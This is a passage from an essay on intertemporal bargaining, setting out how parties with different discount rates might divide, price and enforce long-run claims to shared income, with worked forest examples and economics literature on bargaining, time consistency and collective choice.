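Parties may also divide the years without any agreement if they are paying for the same thing. Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic Public Good Provision under Time Preference Heterogeneity*, studies funders who care about a shared good but discount at different rates. In the simplest cases, patient funders spend nothing early and impatient funders spend nothing later. The impatient funders also have an advantage from moving first.

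Suppose the forest's owners both want to keep a local hospital open. The seller could spend its money on the hospital in the early years, knowing that the buyer would pay for the later ones. The buyer should then avoid paying the seller to give up later income that the seller would have spent early anyway. This problem doesn't arise if one owner wants to help poor households and the other wants clean rivers, because neither would pay for the other's project.

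### Dividing by date, by share or by region

A single handover date is easy to write down and check, but it makes that day extremely important. Nardo's main objection in *Stratified Utopia* is that someone must eventually arrive and evict whoever is there. In Nardo's scenario, after the first million years, those with exotic values come to turn Earth, and everyone on it, into whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure. If each side has its own region of space instead, neither ever has to hand its region over.

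How serious this objection is depends on what is handed over. If the seller is a relief fund and the handover stops an annual payment, the fund can plan for that date, and nobody loses a home unless the fund has promised one. If people live in the forest, the handover affects families who never agreed to it and who may have nowhere else to go. The designer can reduce the harm by forbidding new homes in the last few decades before the handover, or by guaranteeing the residents somewhere to live. A seller who discounts at 5% a year gives these families' losses in year 30 a weight of only 0.22, but that doesn't make eviction any less harmful to them.

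*Stratified Utopia* also argues that boundaries in space have clear precedents in human government, while boundaries in time do not. This seems too strong, since leases, patents and terms of office all end on set dates, and most people hand over what they owe. Nardo's case is unusual because the wait is so long that few courts or governments are likely to last until the end of it.

A changing share avoids transferring everything on a single day. In the logarithmic case, the seller never loses more than about 1% of the forest's income in a year, so the people who depend on that income have decades to adjust. But every year, forever, the parties have to agree on the total income and make the correct payment. A changing share also works only for things that they can divide into small pieces, such as rent. It's hard to see how a group could hold 31% of a temple or a seat of government.

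Dividing by region helps only if the parties care about particular places or if the places produce their goods at different times. Otherwise, parties that differ only in their discount rates gain nothing from it. For example, if the seller takes the eastern half of the forest and the buyer takes the western half, each still gets £500,000 a year for ever, as it would with no deal.

Suppose instead there are two plantations. The old one will earn £1 million a year for forty years and then nothing, and the young one will earn nothing for forty years and £1 million a year after that. If the seller takes the old plantation and the buyer takes the young one, each gets what a handover in year 40 would have given it. Nobody has to leave, and the seller can cut down its own trees whenever it likes without hurting the buyer.

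Nardo's division of the cosmos works partly in this way. Nobody could reach the outermost regions for billions of years, so whoever gets them must be willing to wait. Dividing the cosmos by distance from Earth therefore also divides it by date, at least for regions far enough away. For goods that are all in one place, such as the forest or an endowment, the designer has no such boundary.

A permanent region can also be an expensive way to please an impatient seller. Suppose the seller in the two-phase deal with a handover in year 30 asks to keep a tenth of the forest for ever. This would cost the buyer about £7.4 million in present value but would be worth only about £450,000 to a seller that discounts at 5%. Moving the whole handover to year 40 would cost the buyer slightly less, about £7 million, and would be worth about £1.8 million to the seller. The permanent tenth makes sense only if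 the seller has a lasting need that its discount rate does not reflect.

Two groups can also want the same place. Nardo mentions the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, where some people would mourn if the Jewish temple were never rebuilt and others would mourn the destruction of the Al-Aqsa Mosque. Neither dividing the site nor handing it over at a set date would satisfy both groups.

Many sellers will need different terms for different goods. If the forest contained the seller's family graveyard, the owners could leave the graveyard with the seller for ever, since it earns no income and the buyer has no use for it. They could then divide the timber income by date, with a minimum payment if the seller would otherwise get too little.

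## Agreeing a price and paying it early

Suppose the forest's two owners want a simpler deal than a full handover. The seller, which discounts at 5% a year, offers to sell its half of the income from year 100 onwards. The buyer, which discounts at 1%, wants it. Both still value money linearly, so they only have to agree on a price.

From year 100 the claim brings in £500,000 a year for ever. When that stream starts, it will be worth £10 million to the seller, who discounts at 5%. Discounting over the hundred-year wait multiplies this by e^(-5), or about 0.0067, so the lowest price the seller will accept now is about £67,000, or 25 days of the forest's whole income. The stream will be worth £50 million to the buyer when it starts, and the wait multiplies this by e^(-1), or about 0.37. The buyer will therefore pay up to £18.4 million now, or about 18 years of the forest's whole income.

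Lowering the seller's discount rate from 5% to 4% would more than triple its limit, to £229,000. A designer who slightly misjudges how patient the seller is could easily propose a price that leaves the seller worse off.

### How the parties might settle on a price

*Bargaining and markets* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1990) traces the formal theory of bargaining to John Nash's work in the early 1950s. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their fallbacks. Here the seller gains the price minus £67,000, and the buyer gains £18.4 million minus the price. The product is largest when the two gains are equal, at a price of £9.2 million. Measuring one party's gains on a different scale would multiply every product by the same factor and leave the agreement unchanged, so nobody has to decide how much relief is worth as much as a clean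 river.

Nash's solution leaves out the haggling, which Rubinstein (1982) modeled in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*. One party proposes a division of the surplus. The other accepts it, or rejects it and makes its own proposal in the next round, and so on without a deadline.

Suppose each round lasts a year. When the buyer proposes, it has to offer the seller only 95.1% of what the seller could get by refusing and making its own proposal a year later. When the seller proposes, it has to leave the buyer 99% of what the buyer could get a year later. Only one pair of proposals meets both conditions. The seller gets 17.1% of the surplus if it goes first and 16.3% if the buyer does. As the rounds get shorter, both figures approach

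r_buyer ÷ (r_buyer + r_seller) = 1 ÷ (1 + 5), or one sixth.

*On Equilibria of N-seller and N-buyer Bargaining Games* (2015) removes the advantage of going first in another way, by letting the parties bid for the right to make the opening offer. With yearly rounds, its formula gives the seller 16.9%.

Giving the seller one sixth of the surplus sets the price at £3.1 million, which is a third of the Nash price but 46 times the lowest price the seller would accept.

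The two answers differ because they rest on different assumptions about why the parties agree. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares two models. In the first, the parties hurry because they discount the future, and in the second, because the talks might break down. Both approach a Nash solution as the pressure to agree becomes very small, but the gains reflect the parties' patience only in the first. The better prediction is £3.1 million if the owners can talk for as long as they like, and £9.2 million if either might lose its mandate next month and both face the same risk.

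The one-sixth result also assumes that a delay in signing pushes back the whole deal, so the claim always starts a hundred years after signature. If the claim starts on a fixed calendar date, the buyer loses very little by waiting, because waiting postpones the payment but not the claim. Working backwards from the start date under the same rules gives a price today of only about £830,000. This is what the claim would be worth to a party that discounted at 3%, the average of the two owners' rates. A seller should therefore try to negotiate for a claim that starts a set number of years after signature.

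Legal fees could matter more than either party's discount rate. Rubinstein also considered parties that pay a fixed cost for each round of bargaining, such as legal fees, instead of discounting. If the party that proposes first has the lower cost, it takes the whole surplus.

Long-run patience creates the gains from this bargain, but it may not help much in negotiating the price. Kodritsch (2013), in *Essays on Bargaining Theory and Welfare when Preferences are Time-Inconsistent*, extended Rubinstein's model to people who especially dislike waiting for something they could have at once. They still agree immediately, and the split depends only on how they feel about a single round of delay. A trust that plans for the next ten thousand years would therefore bargain like an impatient party if its director wanted a signature before the annual meeting.

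The same rules can pick the handover date in a two-phase deal:

| Rule | Price of the claim from year 100 | Handover date in a two-phase deal |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's limit | £67,000 | Year 14 |
| Alternating offers, with discounting the only pressure | £3.1 million | Year 20 |
| Nash solution with equal weights | £9.2 million | Between years 32 and 33 |
| Buyer's limit | £18.4 million | Year 69 |

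Owners who negotiate only over permanent shares can miss these gains. Houba and Wen (2006), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model with Different Time Preferences*, studied two players dividing an endless stream who can only agree on fixed, permanent shares. The impatient player then cannot trade later payoffs for earlier ones, so both players can do better by delaying agreement for a while. Suppose threats had pushed the forest's seller towards a permanent 45%, leaving the buyer with 55%. Both would prefer to keep equal halves for fifty years and then give the buyer everything, because the seller values that arrangement at 46% of the forest and the buyer values it at 80%. The designer should get both sides to include dates in their offers from the start.

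### Competition and fairness

More buyers would help the seller. If a rival buyer also discounted at 1%, neither buyer could expect to buy the claim for much less than £18.4 million. A rival that discounted at 2% would drop out at £3.4 million, so the seller would get at least that. Several sellers offering similar claims to one buyer would push the price towards £67,000.

*Competitive bargaining equilibrium* (Dávila and Eeckhout, 2008) shows that two parties on their own can also reach a competitive price under the right rules. Each party in turn names a price and a maximum quantity. The other chooses how much to trade at that price, up to the maximum, or refuses and makes its own offer. As the loss from waiting between offers shrinks to zero, the result approaches that of a competitive market, whichever party is more patient.

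The maximum quantity is essential. Without it, a party that offers an attractive price can't stop the other from demanding too much at that price, and the two can get stuck with an inefficient trade.

For owners with logarithmic value, the competitive outcome is the gradual division in which the seller starts with 83% of the income. Dávila and Eeckhout's proof doesn't cover linear value or an infinite number of years, but for comparison, competitive prices between the two owners with linear value would put the handover near year 36, about fifteen years later than under alternating offers. The seller's poor result in Rubinstein's model is therefore due in large part to the rules of negotiation, which a designer may be able to choose.

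Some experimental evidence suggests that patience helps a little. In *Patience Is Power* (Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2024), pairs of people divided a sum of money by alternating offers. All the bargaining took place in one session, but each rejection delayed payment by a week for some participants and by a month for others, and both members of a pair knew which delays applied. Those with the shorter delays got more, but by less than 3.5% of the sum on average. About half of all opening offers were equal splits. When everyone's payment was delayed by a further week, the advantage was no longer statistically significant, so it seems to depend on the chance of immediate payment.

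In an earlier experiment that Kim and colleagues discuss, Manzini (2001) told participants how patient their opponents were and found that this had almost no effect on their opening offers.

Neither experiment closely matches a bargain between institutions over centuries. In the 2024 experiment, each rejection also had a 25% chance of ending the talks. That risk was the same for both sides and probably mattered more than a few weeks' wait, so theory would also predict a nearly equal split. Still, the popularity of equal splits suggests that many people would reject a deal that gave them one sixth of the gain, let alone one that gave them almost nothing.

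### Whether a very low price exploits the seller

At a price of £70,000, the seller would gain about £2,600 and the buyer about £18.3 million. Many people would call this exploitation. The idea that a just exchange involves some kind of equality between the goods goes back at least to Aristotle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

The usual reply would be that the seller loses nothing it values. It prefers £70,000 now to the income from year 100, and it is free to refuse. If the buyer is allowed to walk away and leave the seller with no deal, it is hard to see how offering the seller something better could be wrong.

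Whether this reply succeeds depends partly on what exploitation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes several rival definitions. Tormey (1974) held that the exploited party must lose, in which case a seller that really is a pure discounter can't be exploited at any price above £67,000. On Benn's 1988 definition, it depends on whether the party had a reasonable alternative and whether what it received was out of proportion to what it gave. The forest's seller has an alternative, since it can keep its half, but a party selling to survive a few bad years may not. Even a price well above that party's stated limit could then be exploitative.

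The reply shows that a pure discounter isn't harmed, but not that the buyer should get nearly all of the gain. The seller cares little about year 100, but it cares about money today as much as anyone does and would have been very happy with £9 million. A designer who wants to avoid the complaint can invite rival bids or guarantee the seller a minimum share of the gain. The reply also covers only the seller's present values, and the people its successors will want to help in year 150 may view the deal differently.

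A low price is much harder to defend if the buyer got it by making the seller's fallback worse. According to Forethought's essay on compromise, there is a danger that one party will extort another by committing to damage something the other cares about. If the two sides split the gains equally, each £2 million of harm the buyer could credibly threaten at no cost to itself would lower the price by £1 million. Anyone judging the bargain should therefore compare it with what the seller would have had without the threat.

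### What the buyer can pay with

The buyer may agree to pay £9.2 million and then be unable to, because income the forest will earn in year 150 can't be handed to the seller this year. The buyer can pay only with goods it holds now, with loans, or by working for the seller, perhaps by managing the seller's half of the forest for free.

Suppose the buyer has no savings, only its £500,000 a year from the forest. If it gives all of that to the seller, about seven and a half years of payments are worth as much to the seller as £3.1 million today. Those payments cost the buyer £3.6 million in present value, because the seller discounts later payments more heavily than the buyer does.

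Paying the equivalent of £9.2 million in this way would take 51 years and cost the buyer £20.1 million, which is more than the whole claim is worth to it. Once the parties allow for this, the Nash solution would instead have the buyer give up its income for about sixteen and a half years, which is worth £5.6 million to the seller and costs the buyer £7.6 million.

A loan can solve the problem if a lender has the money today. If the buyer borrows £9.2 million at 3% and puts all its forest income toward repayment, it clears the debt in about 27 years. The present cost to the buyer is £11.8 million, so it still gains £6.6 million from the deal. But there is nobody to borrow from if the bargain covers everything that exists or every potential lender is already a party to it.

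A buyer that can borrow at 3% can probably also save at close to 3%, so each pound it gives the seller today could instead grow to about £20 in a century. By saving £830,000 now, the buyer could give itself £500,000 a year from year 100 on. (This matches the earlier figure because the assumed return happens to equal the average of the owners' discount rates.) It would therefore pay no more than £830,000 for the seller's claim, instead of up to £18.4 million.

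The seller may have outside options too. If it could sell its claim to an investor who wanted a 3% return, it would get the same £830,000 and refuse anything less from the buyer. The seller's minimum would then equal the buyer's maximum, leaving nothing to bargain over. A private bargain is most useful for things ordinary markets don't offer, such as claims many centuries away or goods that savings can't buy, like this particular forest still standing in year 1,000.

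### Why the buyer keeps paying

In a two-phase deal, the buyer pays by giving up its half of the income every year until the handover. Whether it has a reason to keep paying depends on when it gets title to the later income.

Suppose the handover is in year 40, and the buyer loses its title if it stops paying. At the start, the income from year 40 onwards is worth 0.67 of the whole forest to the buyer. This rises to 0.82 by year 20 and 0.90 by year 30, and approaches 1 just before the handover. If the buyer stops paying, it goes back to its half share, worth 0.5 at every date. So as long as the buyer trusts the handover, it always does better by paying, and the advantage grows as the handover gets closer.

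Suppose the buyer receives unconditional title on the day it signs. It could keep its half of the income for the first forty years and still collect everything afterwards. That would be worth 0.84 of the forest at the start, compared with 0.67 if it paid as agreed. Without a court or some other penalty, it has no selfish reason to pay.

The seller's temptation grows in the opposite direction, since it has less and less to gain from the deal as the handover approaches.

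### Forms of payment

Payment in full at the start removes any doubt about whether the buyer will pay and delivers the goods when the seller values them most. Chicago, for example, sold decades of income from its parking meters for a lump sum. But the buyer must find all the money at once and then rely on the seller's successors to respect the claim for a century.

With matched instalments, neither side ever hands over much more than it has received. Suppose the parties agree on a price worth £3.1 million to the seller and spread it over ten years. The buyer pays about £397,000 a year from its forest income, and each payment transfers a tenth of the claim. If the payments stop after four years, the seller keeps the money and the buyer owns four tenths of the claim. The buyer has good reason to continue, because even the first tenth is worth £1.8 million to it. But spreading the price raises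 its present cost to the buyer from £3.1 million to £3.8 million.

In escrow, an independent third party holds something until both sides have done what they promised. Holding the money this way for long would be a mistake, because £3.1 million left in escrow for ten years without interest would be worth only £1.9 million to the seller at the outset. The title deed is much better suited to escrow, because the claim produces nothing before year 100 and so the seller loses nothing by parting with the deed early. The money can then go straight to the seller, and the third party has to remain trustworthy only until the last payment, rather than for the whole century.

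Conditional title needs no third party to hold anything, but a strict version can impose far too large a penalty for a small failure. If the buyer in the two-phase deal pays for 39 years, then misses the fortieth payment of £500,000 and forfeits its title, it loses about £49 million. The seller would get back its half of the forest, worth £10 million to it, instead of one last year of full income worth just under £1 million. The seller would therefore have a strong incentive to dispute a payment or make it arrive late.

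A grace period and an independent judge would help, but a better safeguard is to give the buyer credit for what it has already paid. If the buyer stops after 39 of the 40 years, it should keep thirty-nine fortieths of the seller's later income. A default would then be worth about £730,000 to the seller, less than the £975,000 it expects from the final year of full income. The buyer would also lose by stopping. With this credit, both owners prefer the payments to continue at every date before the handover, so a missed payment is more likely to be accidental than deliberate.

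## Whether the seller will regret the sale

The relief fund accepts £100,000 from the conservation trust and has to hand over £200,000 a century later. Its trustees will very likely wish then that they could keep the money. Most people would call that regret, a word that covers three different complaints.

The trustees might want to reverse a plan, which means they now reject a trade between two future years that the fund's trustees once thought worth making, although only the date has changed. They might instead wish the past had gone otherwise, which means ranking the whole history, including the £100,000 their predecessors spent, below the history in which the fund refused the bargain. Or they might just want to leave the bargain now, because the early money is gone and only the payment is left.

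The fund can want to leave the bargain without having changed its mind. On the day it signed, its first choice would already have been to take the £100,000 and never pay, and that would still be its first choice in year 100, so its wish to leave is a problem of enforcement. It would be more worrying for anyone judging the bargain if the fund reversed its plan, because that would mean its judgement on the day of signing was a poor guide to its own aims.

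### Why a constant rate never reverses a plan

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) asked when people who are free to reconsider a plan will stick to it if everything goes as they expected. People who discount the future exponentially always will.

Take a seller with discount rate r and two plans, A and B, that are identical until year T. Call the value of what they provide in year t a(t) and b(t). In year 0 the seller prefers A if the sum of

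e^(-rt) × [a(t) − b(t)]

over all years from T onwards is positive. When year T arrives, the goods of year t are only t − T years away, so their weight is e^(-r(t−T)). This is the old weight multiplied by e^(rT). Every term in the sum grows by the same factor, so the sum stays positive and the seller still prefers A.

It is easy to imagine that a seller will want more late goods as they come closer. At 5% a year, a pound in year 100 does get twelve times as much weight in year 50 as it had at the start. But so does a pound in year 60, and the seller would exchange one for the other on exactly the terms it would have accepted at signing. (All this assumes that the rate itself stays put.)

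Strotz also proved the converse. If a party's weights depend only on how far away goods are, it must discount at a constant rate to be sure of never reversing a plan. Two future years must keep the same relative weight as they approach, so the weight has to fall by the same proportion with each year of distance. He distinguished weight that depends on distance from weight attached to a calendar date. Someone may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday, and that reason doesn't get stronger as the day comes nearer. Similarly, a fund that wanted extra money for its centenary wouldn't reverse its plans because of that.

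Strotz thought that most people are born overvaluing whatever is closest. A seller with this bias might give every later year half the weight of the present and otherwise discount at only 1% a year. If it owned half the forest's income from year 100 on, it would sell that claim for £9.2 million in cash today. If the buyer offered to pay in two years instead, the seller would want £18.8 million, because it would halve the value of the payment as well as the claim. Yet once the two years had passed, it would accept about £9.4 million in cash.

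A buyer that discounts at 1% would pay no more than £18.8 million in two years' time, so no trade is possible with the delay. The whole gain came from the seller's weakness for immediate money. Strotz would trust people to divide goods among future dates as long as none of those dates was close, and would let them bind themselves if the commitment began a couple of years later. A designer can apply this idea by asking the seller for a second price, payable in two years. If a trade is still possible at that price, the bargain rests on something more lasting than the seller's desire for immediate money.

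#### Three properties that people confuse

Economists have often conflated time consistency with two other properties. Halevy (2015) separates the three in *Time Consistency*. The examples in the table assume the seller is indifferent between the two goods in each pair.

| Property | What must leave the ranking unchanged | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | Postponing both goods equally | Today, £1 now against £2 in year 20 looks the same as £1 in year 50 against £2 in year 70 |
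| Time invariance | Asking the same question at a later date | £1 now against £2 in twenty years looks the same in year 50 as it does today |
| Time consistency | The passing of time, with both dates fixed | £1 in year 50 against £2 in year 70 looks the same in year 50 as it does today |

The examples involve only three judgements: today's view of the near pair, today's view of the distant pair, and the view held in year 50 of the distant pair. Each property makes two of these agree, so any two properties make all three agree, and the third property follows. Halevy proved this in general. Someone can violate stationarity without their later self ever disagreeing with their earlier one. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks time consistency has some intuitive appeal but stationarity has none.

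Halevy also measured all three properties in first-year students at the University of British Columbia. The students chose between $100 and various sums a week later, first with the $100 available immediately and then with the $100 available in four weeks. Four weeks later they faced the immediate choice again. Of the 117 students in the main experiment, 56 made time-consistent choices, and 15 of those 56 violated stationarity. Of the other 61, 25 had made stationary choices on the first day.

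A designer who questioned those 25 only once would not have noticed a problem. The delays were short, and some students probably just needed cash on one of the two days, so the proportions may not carry over to institutions. Asking a seller the same questions twice, several months apart, would still be sensible before it gives anything up permanently.

### Looking back on the sale

Strotz's proof covers trades among future goods. Whether the fund wishes the past had gone differently depends on how much weight it gives to goods it has already used, and its discount rate for the future doesn't determine that weight.

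| How the fund weighs the past in year 100 | The £100,000 it received counts as | The £200,000 it gives up counts as |
|---|---|---|
| It multiplies the value of the whole history by e^(rT) | £272,000 | £200,000 |
| It weighs past and present years equally | £100,000 | £200,000 |
| Memories fade at 1% a year | £37,000 | £200,000 |
| Only the present and future count | £0 | £200,000 |

In the first row, the fund's weights on all years, past and future, grow by the same factor as time passes. It therefore ranks whole histories just as it did when it signed, and it is glad it sold. Strotz's own formulas work this way, but they require the fund to care almost three times as much about relief it gave a century ago as about relief it gives today, and few people feel that way.

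On any of the other views, the fund wishes it had sold less. This is true even if it gives past and present spending equal weight, because a seller normally gives up more pounds than it received. At this price, the fund avoids regret only if it values a pound spent a century ago at least as much as two pounds spent now.

Caplin and Leahy (2004), in *The social discount rate*, use this kind of regret to argue for patience. Governments usually treat the rate at which people discount the future in private choices as the right one for public projects. On this view, as Findley (2016) explains in *Dynamic Consistency and Regret*, if people save little for retirement, the government should assume that a poor old age suits them best. Caplin and Leahy reply that the person spending the money is only one of several with an interest in the decision. If the same person at seventy also counts, private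 choices are the most short-sighted of all the arrangements in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. Every other such arrangement gives the seventy-year-old some say and is more patient, so they conclude that policymakers should be more patient than private citizens.

A similar objection to the sale is that the fund in year 100 had no say in the price, which the fund in year 0 chose. Ray, Vellodi and Wang (2017), in *Backward Discounting*, model people who give their later selves a say from the start. These people discount the past as well as the future, and put some weight on how their life will look from a later age, such as retirement. In one numerical example, a thirty-year-old who gives the retired self as much weight as the present one saves 47% of current income instead of 34%.

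The relief fund would respond in the same way. Suppose it discounts both the past and the future at 1% a year and gives some weight to the judgement of its trustees in year 100. Once that weight passes about 14%, the fund will refuse to give up £200,000 in year 100 for £100,000 today. If it gives today's trustees and those in year 100 equal weight, a pound in year 100 matters as much as a pound today, so the fund will give up no more than £100,000. The trust needs at least £111,000, so no bargain is possible.

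Trying to avoid regret about the past in this way leads a seller to reverse plans it could never otherwise have reversed, because the combined weights no longer fall at a constant rate. In year 0, the fund with equal weights would rather have £1 in year 100 than £1.10 in year 50, but in year 50 its trustees prefer the £1.10.

Hindsight also creates a conflict of interest for whoever advises the seller. Ray and colleagues imagine a manager who pays out a client's money over several years and then receives a letter of recommendation from the client. The client remembers recent payments best, so the manager has a reason to pay late. An adviser whose reputation depends on the fund's later trustees likewise has a reason to talk the fund out of a sale that would suit it now.

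The later trustees' regret should count very little against the bargain if they care only about the present and future. They would then object to almost everything their predecessors spent, including money that saved lives, so their objection doesn't help identify bad bargains. It is more reasonable for them to care about the past, but less as it recedes. Even then, the trustees in year 100 are no more neutral than those in year 0, since each group favours its own time. Their regret justifies giving them some weight when setting the price, but not letting them decide alone.

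### Discounting from a founding date or from the present

An institution can also count the years from its founding instead of from the present. The fund's charter could permanently fix the weight of relief in year t at e^(-0.01t).

Whether a fund discounts from its founding or from the moving present makes no difference to trades between later years. Either way, it treats £1 in year 200 as equal to £2.72 in year 300, and still does when year 200 arrives, so it never comes to want more late goods than it planned for. When it looks back, however, a fund that discounts from its founding applies its original weights to the whole history, as in the first row of the table above, so it never wishes it had sold less.

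A fund that discounts from the present and one that discounts from its founding also behave differently when late goods compete with something they don't discount. Suppose each has sold its half of the forest's income from year 300, and in year 300 could get away with keeping that income. Each dislikes breaking its word, at any date, as much as losing £5 million of relief at full weight. The fund that discounts from the present values the income at £50 million, so it breaks its word. The founding-date fund gives the same income a weight of only 0.05, which makes it worth £2.5 million, so it keeps its word. It would be tempted to break it only in the first 230 years.

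A charter that counts from the founding may make a seller trustworthy, but its shrinking weights apply to the poor households too. By year 1,000 the fund would value all its future relief work at about £2,300 in founding-year terms, and its trustees might abandon the whole programme to avoid a small inconvenience that they don't discount. The charter should therefore apply the same weights to everything the fund cares about, or use them only to judge the bargain.

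Counting from a fixed date also makes it safe to use a changing discount rate. Suppose the charter lowers the weight of relief by 5% a year until year 50 and by 1% a year afterwards. The trustees in year 50 will compare years 60 and 70 at 1%, just as the founders did. The fund is time-consistent but not time-invariant, since an identical fund founded fifty years later would apply the 5% rate to those same years. This matters a great deal when the seller is a group.

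### When the seller is a group

Suppose half the members of a group discount at 5% and half at 1%, and the group weighs all of them equally. Each member is consistent. The group can choose between 1 unit of a good in year 50 and 1.6 units in year 70.

In year 0, the group compares 1 unit in year 50 with 1.6 units in year 70. The unit in year 50 has a weight of 0.082 for the impatient members and 0.607 for the patient ones, an average of 0.344. A unit in year 70 has an average weight of 0.263, so 1.6 units are worth 0.421, and the group plans to wait. In year 50, the unit available immediately has a weight of 1 for everyone, while the 1.6 units are worth 0.59 to the impatient members and 1.31 to the patient ones. Their average value is 0.95, so the group takes the 1 unit instead.

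In year 0, the impatient members care so little about either date that the patient members in effect decide. By year 50, the impatient members care about the choice again, and the group still gives their preferences equal weight. So the group always plans to be patient later but chooses impatiently when the time comes, even though no member has changed their mind.

After this reversal, the group in year 50 wants to give up late goods for earlier ones on worse terms than it would have accepted in year 0. The reversal therefore won't make a group that has sold its far-future claims want them back. It will make the group want to sell whatever it kept, such as a guaranteed minimum, so a ban on selling the minimum has to be able to withstand the group's own later votes. The greater danger is that a buyer that is a group may sincerely agree to give up income in year 50 for more in year 70, then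 refuse when the payment is due.

#### How the group's rate falls

Gollier and Zeckhauser's fifth proposition shows when a group becomes more patient over time, as the forest's two owners do. If each member discounts at a constant rate, the group's discount rate δ̄ falls over time whenever every member's tolerance for ups and downs, τ, increases with the amount they have. If τ decreases with the amount, δ̄ rises.

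Patient members get more goods each year, so their tolerance grows and their low rates count for more in the average. With a steady total income, the yearly change works out as

−Σ τ′ τ (δ − δ̄)² ÷ Σ τ,

where τ′ is the increase in a member's tolerance for each extra pound, and both sums run over all the members. The squares can't be negative, so the sign depends entirely on τ′. With logarithmic value τ′ is 1, and δ̄ falls each year by the weighted variance of the members' rates. For the forest's owners that is about 0.02 percentage points in the first year and 0.04 around year 40, when their shares are equal and they disagree with equal force.

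*Discounting under Disagreement* (Heal and Millner, 2013) extends this to groups that can choose how much of a shared resource to use up. The discount rate that describes the group's choices approaches the lowest rate of any member.

#### Why no compromise rate works

*Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2012) considers groups whose members all have different discount rates but have to share a single stream of goods, such as the budget of one hospital. It proves that the only time-consistent way to combine their preferences that also respects unanimous wishes is to follow one member and ignore the rest. If the group instead adopts a constant rate that lies between its members' rates and matches none of them, it will avoid reversals but sometimes override a preference that every member shares.

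The proof first uses an older result by the economist Tjalling Koopmans, which implies that a time-consistent group must discount at a constant rate. If no member discounts at that rate, one can always construct two budgets such that every member prefers the first but the group prefers the second.

In one example, one member of a group cares only about the first year and the other weighs every year equally. They compromise by giving each year half the weight of the year before. A level budget gives a hospital £1 million in each of three years, and the alternative gives it £1.1 million, £0.4 million and £1.6 million. The impatient member prefers the alternative because the first year is better, and the patient member prefers it because the total is higher. With the compromise weights, the level budget is worth £1.75 million and the alternative £1.70 million, so the group would choose the level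 budget even though both members prefer the alternative.

Voting leads to a different problem, because majority preferences can form a cycle. This happens if we add a third member who really does halve the weight each year, and a third budget of £1.2 million, £0.4 million and £1.3 million. The alternative beats the level budget by two votes to one, the new budget beats the alternative by two to one, and the level budget beats the new one by two to one. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore decide the result. According to Jackson and Yariv, the cycles disappear if, for every pair of options, the advantage of one over the other moves in only one direction over time. A designer who wants a board's approval can restrict the menu to options that meet this condition.

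Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, tested whether people who choose for others behave like this. In the design they presented two years earlier, 96 people acted as planners and each made about 35 choices for groups of three. In a typical choice, one member's payment kept only 20% of its value for each period of delay, and another's kept 90%. The planner received 80 whatever happened.

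The options were 105 immediately or 160 one period later. The immediate payment was worth 105 to each of the two members, and the later one was worth 32 to one and 144 to the other, so the immediate payment had the higher total. When both options were postponed by one period, the earlier payment was worth 21 and 95 and the later one 6 and 130, so the later payment had the higher total. A planner who added up the members' payoffs would therefore prefer the later payment when both were a period further away, but switch to the earlier one once it was available immediately.

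Three quarters of the planners showed this bias towards the present, and fewer than 2% were time consistent. About a third acted as if they cared only about the total, while the rest also considered how equally it was shared. The planners saw the payoffs with the discounting already applied and nobody waited for any money, so their own impatience can't explain the result. This is good evidence that adding up other people's interests is enough to produce reversals. It is weaker evidence about how experienced trustees working from a charter would behave.

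### Keeping a group to its plan

Heal and Millner point out that an inconsistent group can still carry out its plan if any change needs everyone's agreement. Suppose the group starts with an efficient plan, meaning no other plan is better for some members without being worse for others. If every member preferred some new plan in year 50, they would all have preferred it in year 0 too, because each member is consistent. Then the original plan would not have been efficient. So at least one member will veto any change proposed later.

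In the example above, the members who discount at 1% would refuse to take 1 unit in year 50, even though the group's average rate has changed, because the later 1.6 units are worth 1.31 to them. A unanimity rule is easy to write into a charter, but it needs the patient members, or people who share their aims, to be there in year 50 and to have real power to say no. It also lets one member block a change that a flood or a war has made necessary, so the charter needs an emergency exception that a majority can't easily abuse.

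Four years after revising that paper, Millner and Heal questioned the impossibility result itself in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* (2018). They argue that it mixes up the properties that Halevy separated. A group that follows no single member can't have stationary preferences, but it can be time consistent if it gives up time invariance. We can't learn which of the two a group should keep from what people choose for themselves, because a person with a constant discount rate has both. Millner and Heal think time invariance is often the worse one to keep.

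In practice, the group has to measure time from its founding date. If it always weights year t by the average of e^(-0.05t) and e^(-0.01t), it will still prefer the 1.6 units when year 50 arrives. This amounts to shifting weight toward the patient half of the group, from 50% at the founding to 88% by year 50 and 98% by year 100.

*On the time consistency of collective preferences* (Alcalá, 2018) gives the general rule. Each year, the group multiplies each member's weight by the fraction of a good's value that remains, for that member, after a year's delay, then rescales the weights to add up to one. Alcalá shows that the same shifting weights arise when a group shares and invests its wealth efficiently, so they need not be an arbitrary way to keep the group consistent.

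Hayashi and Lombardi (2020), in *Social discount rate*, doubt that any group would keep to such a rule. They imagine a patient person and one who cares only about today. An efficient plan gives both something on the first day and the impatient person nothing after that. But on the second day, the impatient person cares about the second day, and Hayashi and Lombardi suspect that a planner could not go through with the plan. They also call this kind of consistency trivial, because a group can pick any ranking on the first day and promise to stick to it.

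Hayashi and Lombardi propose using a single member's discount rate for the whole group, such as the median. That prevents reversals, but it gives up some of the gains from letting impatient members have their share early. Those gains are the reason a group sells far-future claims, so shifting weights seem the better choice here. Hayashi and Lombardi's objection is a good reason to pair shifting weights with a guaranteed minimum, so that nobody faces a second day with nothing.

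### Successors who never agreed

In the cases so far, the party facing the handover either signed the bargain or belonged to the group that did. Over a long bargain, it will usually be a successor. Strotz compared a person's later selves to brothers who inherit an estate. The oldest decides each year how to share the income, and everyone knows that he will die next and leave the decision to the next brother. He can put the money in an irrevocable trust, or favour the people he loves while he has the chance. Strotz could find no neutral standpoint from which to say whose wishes should prevail. The same problem arises between a signer and its successors, who really are separate parties.

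A successor who discounts at the same 5% as the forest's original seller will agree with all the seller's judgements about trades between future years, but it can still object to the sale. The seller signed because it was going to receive the early income. The successor gets none of that income and only has to give up the later part, so even if it would have accepted the whole trade, it need not accept this half.

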